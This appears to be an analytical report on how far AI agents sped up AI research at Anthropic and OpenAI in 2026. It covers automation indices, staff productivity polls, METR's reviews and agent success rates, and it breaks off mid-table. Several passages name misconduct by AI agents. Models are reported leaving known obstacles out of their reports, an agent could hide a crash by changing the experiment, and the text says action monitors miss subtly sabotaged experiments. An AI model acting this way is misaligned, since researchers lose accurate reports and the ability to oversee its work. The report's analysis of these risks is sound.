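The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a modest general improvement, because the index measures how much work has crossed a threshold, and a small improvement can push a lot of work across at once. Suppose each task has a precise level, with 3.9 counting as AL3 and 4.0 as AL4, and the levels form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the average level is 3.0, about 0.6% of tasks reach AL4. If the average rises to 3.74, 26% reach AL4 and 97% are at AL3 or above.

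An increase of three-quarters of a level would be enough to produce figures like Anthropic's. Another half a level would raise the share at AL4 or above to about 73%. These numbers are illustrative, since the true spread of levels may be quite different, but they show why the share could keep rising steeply at the same pace of improvement.

### What AL4 leaves to people

At AL4, the researcher in the learning-rate example would ask whether a falling learning rate helps, and the agent would choose the number of runs, write the code, repair the crash and report an answer for her to check. At AL3, she would have specified the comparison and put the pieces together herself. At either level, she decides whether the question is worth asking and whether to use the new schedule in a larger model. In one employee's words, "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate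 them".

The amount of supervision is harder to determine. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform were doing research and engineering work at any given time in August. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, including those in sales and finance, so that is nearly six agents per employee. People can't watch that many agents step by step, so most supervision must consist of reading what the agents hand back.

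Anthropic leaves much of the moment-to-moment monitoring of its agents to software. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person. This monitoring is useful against dangerous actions but a poor defence against bad experiments, because an agent that capped the updates in only three of six runs, for example, would be making an ordinary edit to a file.

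The missing AL5 partly reflects Anthropic's policy. If a company requires a person to approve important work, that work can't reach AL5, however capable the model becomes. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) without human oversight. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in an updated version of the prospectus that it didn't expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision, even if this became technically possible.

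AI's ability is also a limit. METR examined Anthropic's work in the autumn of 2026 and found that people remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from researchers who used AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This conclusion is compatible with the index, since automation levels don't measure a task's importance.

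### Claude as the judge of Claude

Claude both investigated the tasks and rated them, so the 26% is largely Claude's assessment of its own role. A separate instance of Claude did the rating, so the investigator didn't rate its own report. But copies of the same model, or closely related models, are likely to make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated judges.

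Relying on written records probably inflates the figure, because they include every command an agent runs but miss unrecorded decisions, such as a researcher dropping an idea on the way home. Anthropic drew up its list of tasks from July records, so it presumably rated February in retrospect. People may not have written down what Claude did early in the year, which would make February look less automated than it was and the rise look steeper.

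Claude could also be too strict, for example by treating any human comment as close direction. Small errors in either direction matter because so much of the work may lie near the boundary between AL3 and AL4. With the bell curve above, a reported share of 26% would mean a true share of about 13% if Claude rated every task a fifth of a level too high, or 44% if it rated every task a fifth of a level too low. Either way, the share would still have risen a great deal since February, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the August figure.

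Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method for comparing laboratories' figures. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor measurements like this one. The evaluators could test the index with fairly little effort by asking the people responsible for a few hundred of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's answers.

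## How much faster Anthropic's research became: staff estimates and outside checks

The automation index isn't enough to determine how much Anthropic's research has sped up, because a laboratory could hand a lot of work to agents without its models improving any faster. The evidence on speed comes from the company's staff, from outsiders who questioned their estimates, and from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The estimates run from about 1.5x to 12x. Some of that spread is uncertainty, and some arises because people compared one person's output with a whole company's progress.

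### The poll of March 2026

In Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people could produce about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as with no AI. Limiting the question to projects people would have taken on anyway should exclude work like the 800 error fixes.

The limit doesn't remove the problem of extra work within a project. The researcher in the learning-rate example would have compared two schedules even without an agent. With an agent, she might compare ten in the same afternoon and reasonably say that her output was five times larger. But if the other eight schedules taught her nothing, she learned no more than she would have from the first two.

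Respondents also had to imagine working without AI, which some of them had not done for a long time. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases or the details of the question. The company still thought it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff did their core work several times faster.

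Technical workers elsewhere gave lower figures in a METR survey, estimating that AI made their work 2x as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3x a year earlier. Value is a stricter measure than output, since unimportant extra work adds little to it, so the gap between the two surveys may be smaller than it appears. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate their gains. If so, the answers depend partly on what respondents have read.

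In October, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. These figures came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering.

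### What a true 4x would imply

Anthropic had put the 4x figure in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that outsiders couldn't tell what the number meant. On a strong reading, AI is as useful to Anthropic as having employees who do everything four times as fast without it, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood calls this a "serial labor acceleration" of 4x. On a weaker reading, employees would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI.

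The two readings can give very different speedups. Suppose an agent helps a researcher finish in one week tasks that would have taken her four weeks alone. She would have done a week and a half's worth of those tasks anyway, and the rest are extra plots and side experiments. She is 4x faster on the weaker reading but 1.5x faster on the stronger one, plus whatever the extras are worth.

Redwood then estimated how much a true 4x would speed up AI progress. Let *L* be how many times faster the staff work, and *E* how many times more computing power they have for experiments. If both double, research goes twice as fast. For cases where only one of them rises, Redwood's best guess is

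research speed = *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

With *L* = 4 and no extra computing power, research goes about 2.1 times as fast. But Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research on better methods and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore (2/3 × 2.1) + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times its former rate.

Redwood is unsure of the exponents and considers values for *L* as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. A low value means research depends mostly on computing power, so faster staff soon run out of it for their experiments. The table repeats the calculation with each exponent, including for the later Slack polls.

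| Speed-up of the staff | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x, Redwood's own guess for Mythos Preview | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 4x, median of the March poll | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| 12x, average of the October polls | 1.7x | 2.9x | 4.1x |

The result for 4x mattered because Anthropic uses a doubling of overall progress, which it calls "dramatic acceleration", as a threshold when it assesses the risks of automated research. In the system card, the company estimated that staff would need roughly ten times the uplift it had observed to reach it, which works out to about 40x. Redwood calculated that about 5.3x would be enough, and understood a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require about 8x.

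So if the staff really were four times as fast, Anthropic was already close to its threshold, contrary to its own estimate. Anthropic might have reconciled the two claims with its own model, in which progress responds very weakly to staff productivity. Redwood asked the company to publish any such model or have outsiders review it.

Redwood's own guess of 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, is also uncertain. It rests on the author's judgment, which he described as low in confidence and precision, and on his impression that well-informed Anthropic employees believed the number was closer to 1.5 than to 4. He wanted a new survey of people who understood the different definitions, even if they were not a representative sample. Such a survey would reduce misunderstandings, but people who have thought hard about AI forecasting probably also have firm opinions about what the answer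 should be.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has since published more about the poll's method and said more plainly that it expects the true gain to be smaller. This answers part of Redwood's complaint, but Anthropic did not say how much smaller, and the calculation above requires that number.

By contrast, Thomas Kwa of METR inferred a speedup of more than 2x from the eightfold rise in merged code. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. He reasoned that if research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, with each taking half the time, instant coding would let people do at most twice as much of both, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold rise suggests that more code can partly replace other work, for example when researchers test an idea instead of debating it.

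The inference fails if much of the code is waste. One commenter on Kwa's note reported testing more product ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as before.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic argues in its periodic risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 edition, it concluded that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report with access to some non-public material and decided that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR's finding doesn't show that the risk was high.

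Anthropic planned changes to the section, so METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to take them into account and came to the same verdict. METR published both versions and recommended the original because it covered the text as Anthropic had first submitted it.

In the next edition, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI assistance made its research significantly faster but did not believe that it doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also saw a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure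 was above two.

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

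### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR made this second review during a larger investigation that ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The effort took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

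The evaluators received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcounts, lines of code, and surveys in which teams estimated their own uplift. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The claim covers only well-specified tasks. METR described its uncertainty as high and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

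Few people can check this conclusion. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In his post, quoted by ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing what drove the speed-up would show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions also let Anthropic decide what evidence about its own speed the public can see.

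### Measuring the pace with benchmarks

The most detailed public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and estimates that the rate increased by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the scores rose by about 15 points a year in the earlier period and about 29 in the later one.

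METR's figure is higher than the 1.7x acceleration in Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, since a model can speed up research inside a company long before its public release.

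The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it added models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have trailed its rivals in 2025 and that some of its later gain was catching up, in which case 1.4 would be closer to the truth. It also suggests that other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make their past scores too high and 1.4 too low.

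Another weakness is that benchmarks need tasks with clear answers. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, and training improves models fastest on such work, so the AECI could exaggerate progress on everything else. METR lists this among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, along with the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world impact.

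### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, so larger training runs don't explain the speed-up. It is much less certain about the other causes. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the causes. One person told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could have contributed, so it is difficult to say what percentage of the speedup came from each.

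The timing of automation supports METR's caution about 2025. Globaia reports that, by Anthropic's index, Claude led 1% of work in March 2026, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. The benchmark trend steepened around October 2025, at least five months before that share began to climb. Work led by Claude therefore cannot have caused the early part of the acceleration, though AI could still have helped as a collaborator.

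METR found that AI still mainly assisted researchers in October 2026, but Globaia reports that they described "signs of life" in fully autonomous work on the most important parts of model training.

Globaia also reports a check on the automation index, in which Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude therefore seems at least as consistent a judge as the staff, although the employees may share their company's assumptions about how much Claude does.

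METR's result also bears on the Slack polls. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, then by the AI Futures Project's reading, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under Redwood's formula with its preferred exponent, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to produce that speedup, which is less than a third of the 12x they reported. With the lowest exponent, though, 12x gives 1.7x, as the table above shows. So the staff may have been exaggerating, or they may have been 12 times as productive at work that was mostly waiting for computing power. METR's figures can't show which explanation is right, and the polls didn't cover delays.

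### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

METR's "about twice" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" are based on different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. METR compared Anthropic's research speed with its own past speed and counted every cause of the speed-up, including hiring. Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with how fast the same research would go without AI.

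METR's estimate falls to about 1.7x if we count only the speedup due to AI. That figure is relative to March 2024 through October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already used AI. If AI made research 10% faster in that period, the total speedup compared with no AI at all is almost 1.9x. METR's ranges are too wide for an estimate of 1.9x to show which side of the threshold the company is on.

The estimates in Anthropic's own system cards were lower but moved in the same direction. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published its assessment, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x. That lower bound is compatible with METR's result but does not demonstrate a doubling. thezvi also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who judged from the full assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the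 "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's formal review was more cautious and said only that a crossing by the July models was plausible.

A one-time jump can also look like a lasting increase in pace. If Anthropic's models had kept improving at 15 points a year but gained an extra 14 points from a single advance, such as one unusually successful training run, they would have risen 29 points after a year, about the same as if the pace had doubled. Globaia cites writers at the publication *Scheme* who think a one-time jump fits the data as well as a lasting change, and who put the real speed-up at 1.2x to 1.5x if a single larger training run caused the jump. Brinsa reports that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely.

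METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion. The benchmark trend should be clearer by October 2027. Anthropic's scores should rise by about 15 points in the coming year if the extra points came from a single advance, and by about 29 if the pace has doubled.

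## OpenAI in 2026: what researchers use agents for

OpenAI has published figures, mostly from usage logs, on how long its researchers' agents run, what they work on and how often they succeed. Anthropic's automation index instead rates how much of each kind of work Claude leads. OpenAI released its first figures on September 6, 2026, in *Research acceleration*, and an update on November 18. Agents ran far longer in October than in August, but people still came up with nearly all the main ideas.

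### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in its September report it announced that it had one. It defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had succeeded "according to its own metrics".

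The definition is easy to satisfy because it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help counts as "human direction". An agent that finished one three-day task in five, with a researcher correcting it each morning, would arguably qualify. The longest tasks for which OpenAI reported a result in September would take a person four to eight hours, so that result is little evidence about tasks that take a few days.

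The claim is still believable, because the learning-rate experiment is a well-defined research task that might take a person a day or two to code, run and write up, and agents can clearly do work of that kind. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Success will be harder to judge for that goal, because someone will have to decide how much the system advanced either field.

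### How long the agents run

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (running a trained model) a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

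These are the prices OpenAI charges customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own staff have no limits on how much AI they use and that each extra use costs them little. People with that kind of access will start agents on tasks worth much less than the list price, so the research they get from $600 of use a day isn't necessarily worth $600.

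OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so that is 24.8 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the number may sound as if AI were supplying three additional researchers.

But running time doesn't measure output. Suppose an agent monitors the six learning-rate runs for twelve hours and then writes a paragraph about them. It has logged one and a half agent-workdays, but if nothing crashed, it has done very little. An agent that spends the night on a fix that doesn't work logs as much time as if the fix had worked. A faster model would log less time for the same result. In the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues, running time also includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between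 an agent's responses. If OpenAI counted the same way in September, the 25 hours include some waiting.

The 3.1 is also an average, and heavy users pull it up. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours, while those of an employee at the 99th percentile ran for about 71. These figures cover the whole company, and use has grown since, but the typical employee's agents ran for far less than a full night.

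Anthropic's figure for the same month is much higher, about 30,000 agents working at any given time, or nearly six per employee. The difference may be real, or the two companies may count agents differently, for instance in how they treat one that is waiting for a job to finish.

Use rose quickly after August. In October, agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The mid-August figure was per human workday. With a five-day working week, the October figure converts to about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, about 2.6 times the mid-August figure if OpenAI otherwise counted in the same way.

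Spending also grew. In October the median researcher used $2,400 a day, or about $50,000 over 21 working days, and the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. OpenAI concludes that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, since their spending rose 105% in a month while the median rose 62%. That conclusion depends on the starting point. The 90th percentile was roughly 12 times the median in August and a little under 10 times in October, so the gap narrowed in proportion.

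More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's counts in September included subagents, which an agent starts on its own to handle parts of a job. A researcher running 16 agents may therefore have made only two or three requests.

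### OpenAI staff and outside users

Johnston and colleagues compared OpenAI's staff with customers on personal accounts and customers whose employers pay for business accounts. They measured use of Codex and ChatGPT up to June 11, 2026.

| Measure | OpenAI staff | Business accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Share of output tokens that came from Codex | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
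| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

Output tokens are the pieces of words that a model writes. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, such as a team's way of plotting its results. Most users outside OpenAI gave an agent one job at a time. At OpenAI, 28.6% of Codex users had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. Two agents counted as simultaneous if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds, so this threshold was easy to meet.

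The study attributes much of the difference to the work environment, such as access to files, trained staff and established ways of reviewing work. The authors argue that if only the model mattered, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. Changes in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments give this argument some support. Codex accounted for almost none of their AI use in January 2026 and about 20% in early April, then rose to about 75% within a month. During that period the company was running training sessions and collecting regular feedback.

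Still, OpenAI's staff differ from customers in many ways. They know the models well, pay little or nothing, and may have had newer models than customers did. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. The study's authors include OpenAI employees and two academics who worked as paid contractors for the company, which sells Codex. They do warn that OpenAI isn't representative of other organisations.

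Agent use inside the company grew fastest among researchers. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median researcher's monthly output tokens rose more than 50-fold, compared with 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a later figure from the September report, a 124-fold rise since December in the typical research employee's output, presumably also measured in tokens. Multiples this large depend heavily on how little people used agents at the start.

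Johnston and colleagues also estimated how ambitious people's requests were, but only for personal accounts. They used a language model to estimate how long each task in a sample of requests would take an experienced person without AI. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

This probably overstates how much more ambitious requests became, because people who make more requests are more likely to include a big one. If one request in a thousand were for more than eight hours of work, about 2% of people who made 20 requests would have made such a request, compared with about 26% of people who made 300. Requests per person probably didn't rise 15-fold in five months, but any rise would explain some of the growth. The measure also counts requests whether or not the agent completed the work.

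### What the agents work on

To find out what its researchers delegate to agents, OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, most of the tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Research and infrastructure code was still by far the largest category, and high-level planning remained a minimal share.

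Tokens measure how much an agent writes, which is a poor guide to how important the work is. A training script takes thousands of tokens, but an agent can recommend dropping an idea in one sentence. If agents had started to make many of the important decisions, planning might still be a tiny share of their tokens. Monitoring's share may overstate its importance, since an agent that checks a log every few minutes may write something each time.

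In Anthropic's logs from August 2025, about 10% of transcripts involved design or planning. The two results may be compatible, since an agent could discuss the plan briefly in many sessions and still spend most of its tokens on code in every session.

The growth in technical help from agents is also visible in how often researchers ask colleagues for help. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead.

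This is some of the best evidence in the September report. It doesn't depend on survey answers or a language model's judgment, and people with a blocked experiment have a strong reason to go wherever they get useful help. The decline could have other explanations, such as better infrastructure or more questions in private messages. It also doesn't show that the agents' answers were right, because a researcher whose agent makes a crash disappear by changing the experiment has no reason to ask a colleague about it.

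OpenAI also found that researchers were running more experiments each, which it links to both Codex and a larger supply of computing power.

### Success with and without help

In September OpenAI reported that agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July for tasks of several lengths, measured by the time a person would need. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had ended. Agents still needed a lot of steering. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the preceding six months.

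OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks as successes and 20 as failures, and can't determine the outcome of the other 50. The reported success rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. It is probably towards the lower end, because agents tend to do best on tasks with clear outcomes, such as repairing a program that crashes. It is often much less clear whether a schedule improved a model.

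OpenAI's intervention figure covers only the tasks that succeeded. If 60% succeed and over half of those need help, fewer than 30% of attempted tasks succeed unaided. The investor Tunguz misread the figure to mean that agents complete about half of such tasks unaided, and estimated that two eight-hour shifts of agent time, while a researcher is away, are worth about one effective shift.

The November update gives OpenAI's direct estimates of the unaided rate, which rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. At 35%, Tunguz's two shifts amount to about 0.7 of a shift, and only if agents work at the same speed as people.

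Delegating a task is worthwhile if prompting the agent and checking its work take less time than the agent's chance of success multiplied by the time the task would take by hand. By this rule, a researcher could spend up to about 41 minutes on prompting and checking for a three-hour task in March, and 83 minutes in October. For a six-hour task, the limit rose from 47 minutes to just over two hours. The real limits are higher, because an agent that needs one correction has still saved some work.

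Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. iXBT's article and OpenAI's own summary give these rates of success without human help:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

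According to the summary in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". This claim is stronger than the data support, because some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

Agents do well on monitoring and technical questions, where a researcher can usually tell quickly whether the answer helped. Inference systems are harder because the code has to be fast as well as correct and work with a lot of existing software, and a mistake can affect every user of the model. A training environment can be wrong without any visible error. If it rewards the wrong behaviour, the run finishes normally and the model learns that behaviour.

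These differences also make the overall trend harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae. The effect could be large. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code, the success rates in the table would give an overall rate of 36%. If monitoring grew to three-fifths, the overall rate would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

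The September report singles out technical help and monitoring for their growth, and these two categories had the highest success rates in November. The overall success rate could therefore have risen partly because the mix of work changed. Researchers may also have begun to delegate harder tasks within each category, which would hide some real improvement. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing success rates for each kind of work over time.

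### What the agents are worth to researchers

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

These answers imply a speed-up. If a team is as happy with all its people and no frontier agents as with 60% of its people and the agents, the agents must make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive (1/0.6). By the same reasoning, someone who believed agents made people four times as productive, the median estimate in Anthropic's March poll, should be willing to give up three-quarters of the team to keep the agents.

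Redwood Research's formula for research speed converts the answer about computing power into a speedup for staff. With Redwood's preferred exponent of 0.55 for staff, agents are worth giving up 30% of computing power if they make staff at least 1.34 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.3, they would have to make staff at least 2.3 times as fast. The two survey answers agree if the exponent is about 0.41, which is within the range Redwood considered plausible.

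So the survey suggests a gain well below 4x, even though OpenAI asked about newer agents than Anthropic's poll did. The gain might be larger if respondents assumed they would fall back on older agents, because 1.67x would then reflect only the newest agents' advantage over the older ones. People may also be reluctant to give up colleagues, and a team that loses 40% of its members loses their ideas as well as their labor. Still, asking people what they would give up probably makes them think harder than asking how much faster they feel.

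In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. The wording resembles a threshold in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI has since decided that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November update, meets that threshold. It is the company's first publicly released model at that level, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

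A researcher might prefer the model to a human engineer because it answers in seconds and can run as 16 copies, even if the engineer would make fewer mistakes on any one task. The poll therefore doesn't show that the model does everything an engineer does. thezvi also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is a serious fault because a busy researcher may read only those reports.

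Most of the ideas still came from people. OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind two of its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the ideas and said agents helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, staff in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety still credited people with every idea they named.

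The accounts are consistent with what staff said about agents' judgment, though people may give themselves too much credit in such interviews, particularly if an agent's suggestion came up in a long conversation they only half remember. Researchers thought they were still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop", low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. One pre-training researcher had no confidence that people's advantage in choosing ideas would last long.

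The extra agent work has had a modest visible effect on OpenAI's models so far. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Anthropic's models improved by about 29 points a year on its own version of the index after October 2025. OpenAI's slower pace fits METR's suggestion that Anthropic was partly catching up. But it is weak evidence against a recent speed-up at OpenAI, because most of the period came before its researchers used agents heavily, and models trained with that help may not be finished yet.

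## Academic and independent projects where agents wrote the code

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are averages over thousands of people and agents, and most of the records behind them are private. Projects run by a few people are easier to follow from start to finish. The teams often publish the code, the agent's instructions and the failed attempts, and some say which parts of the work they chose to do themselves.

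### Twenty-six ways to reconstruct a scan

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and software uses the measurements to reconstruct an image of the inside. The standard method, filtered back-projection, gives grainy or streaky images when the scan uses little radiation or few angles. Many neural networks do better, but comparing them fairly is slow because someone has to implement each one, connect it to the same data and tune it. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026) estimate that this takes days to months per method. They gave this work to a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with access to a computing cluster.

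The agent started with a written recipe for building a reconstruction program (a "solver"), a guide to the project's files, a fixed procedure for each round of work and a fixed score. The score, called headroom, is

*hr* = max(0, 1 − *E*/*E*₀)

where *E* is the typical error of the solver's image and *E*₀ is the error of filtered back-projection on the same measurements. A solver that halves the error scores 0.5, and one that does no better than the standard method scores 0.

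In each round, the agent read the last result, identified what was wrong with it, changed one thing, stated a hypothesis and ran a job of at most 20 minutes. It then kept or discarded the change based on the score. It worked on real low-dose scans from the Mayo Clinic and simulated breast scans with few angles and no noise. The campaign took about three weeks, 1,100 rounds and 134 GPU-hours, or roughly seven minutes of computing per round. The agent used one set of scans to choose among its solvers and saw no scores from the separate test scans until the search ended.

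The agent wrote every line of code, but people were involved at each stage:

| Part of the project | The agent | People |
|---|---|---|
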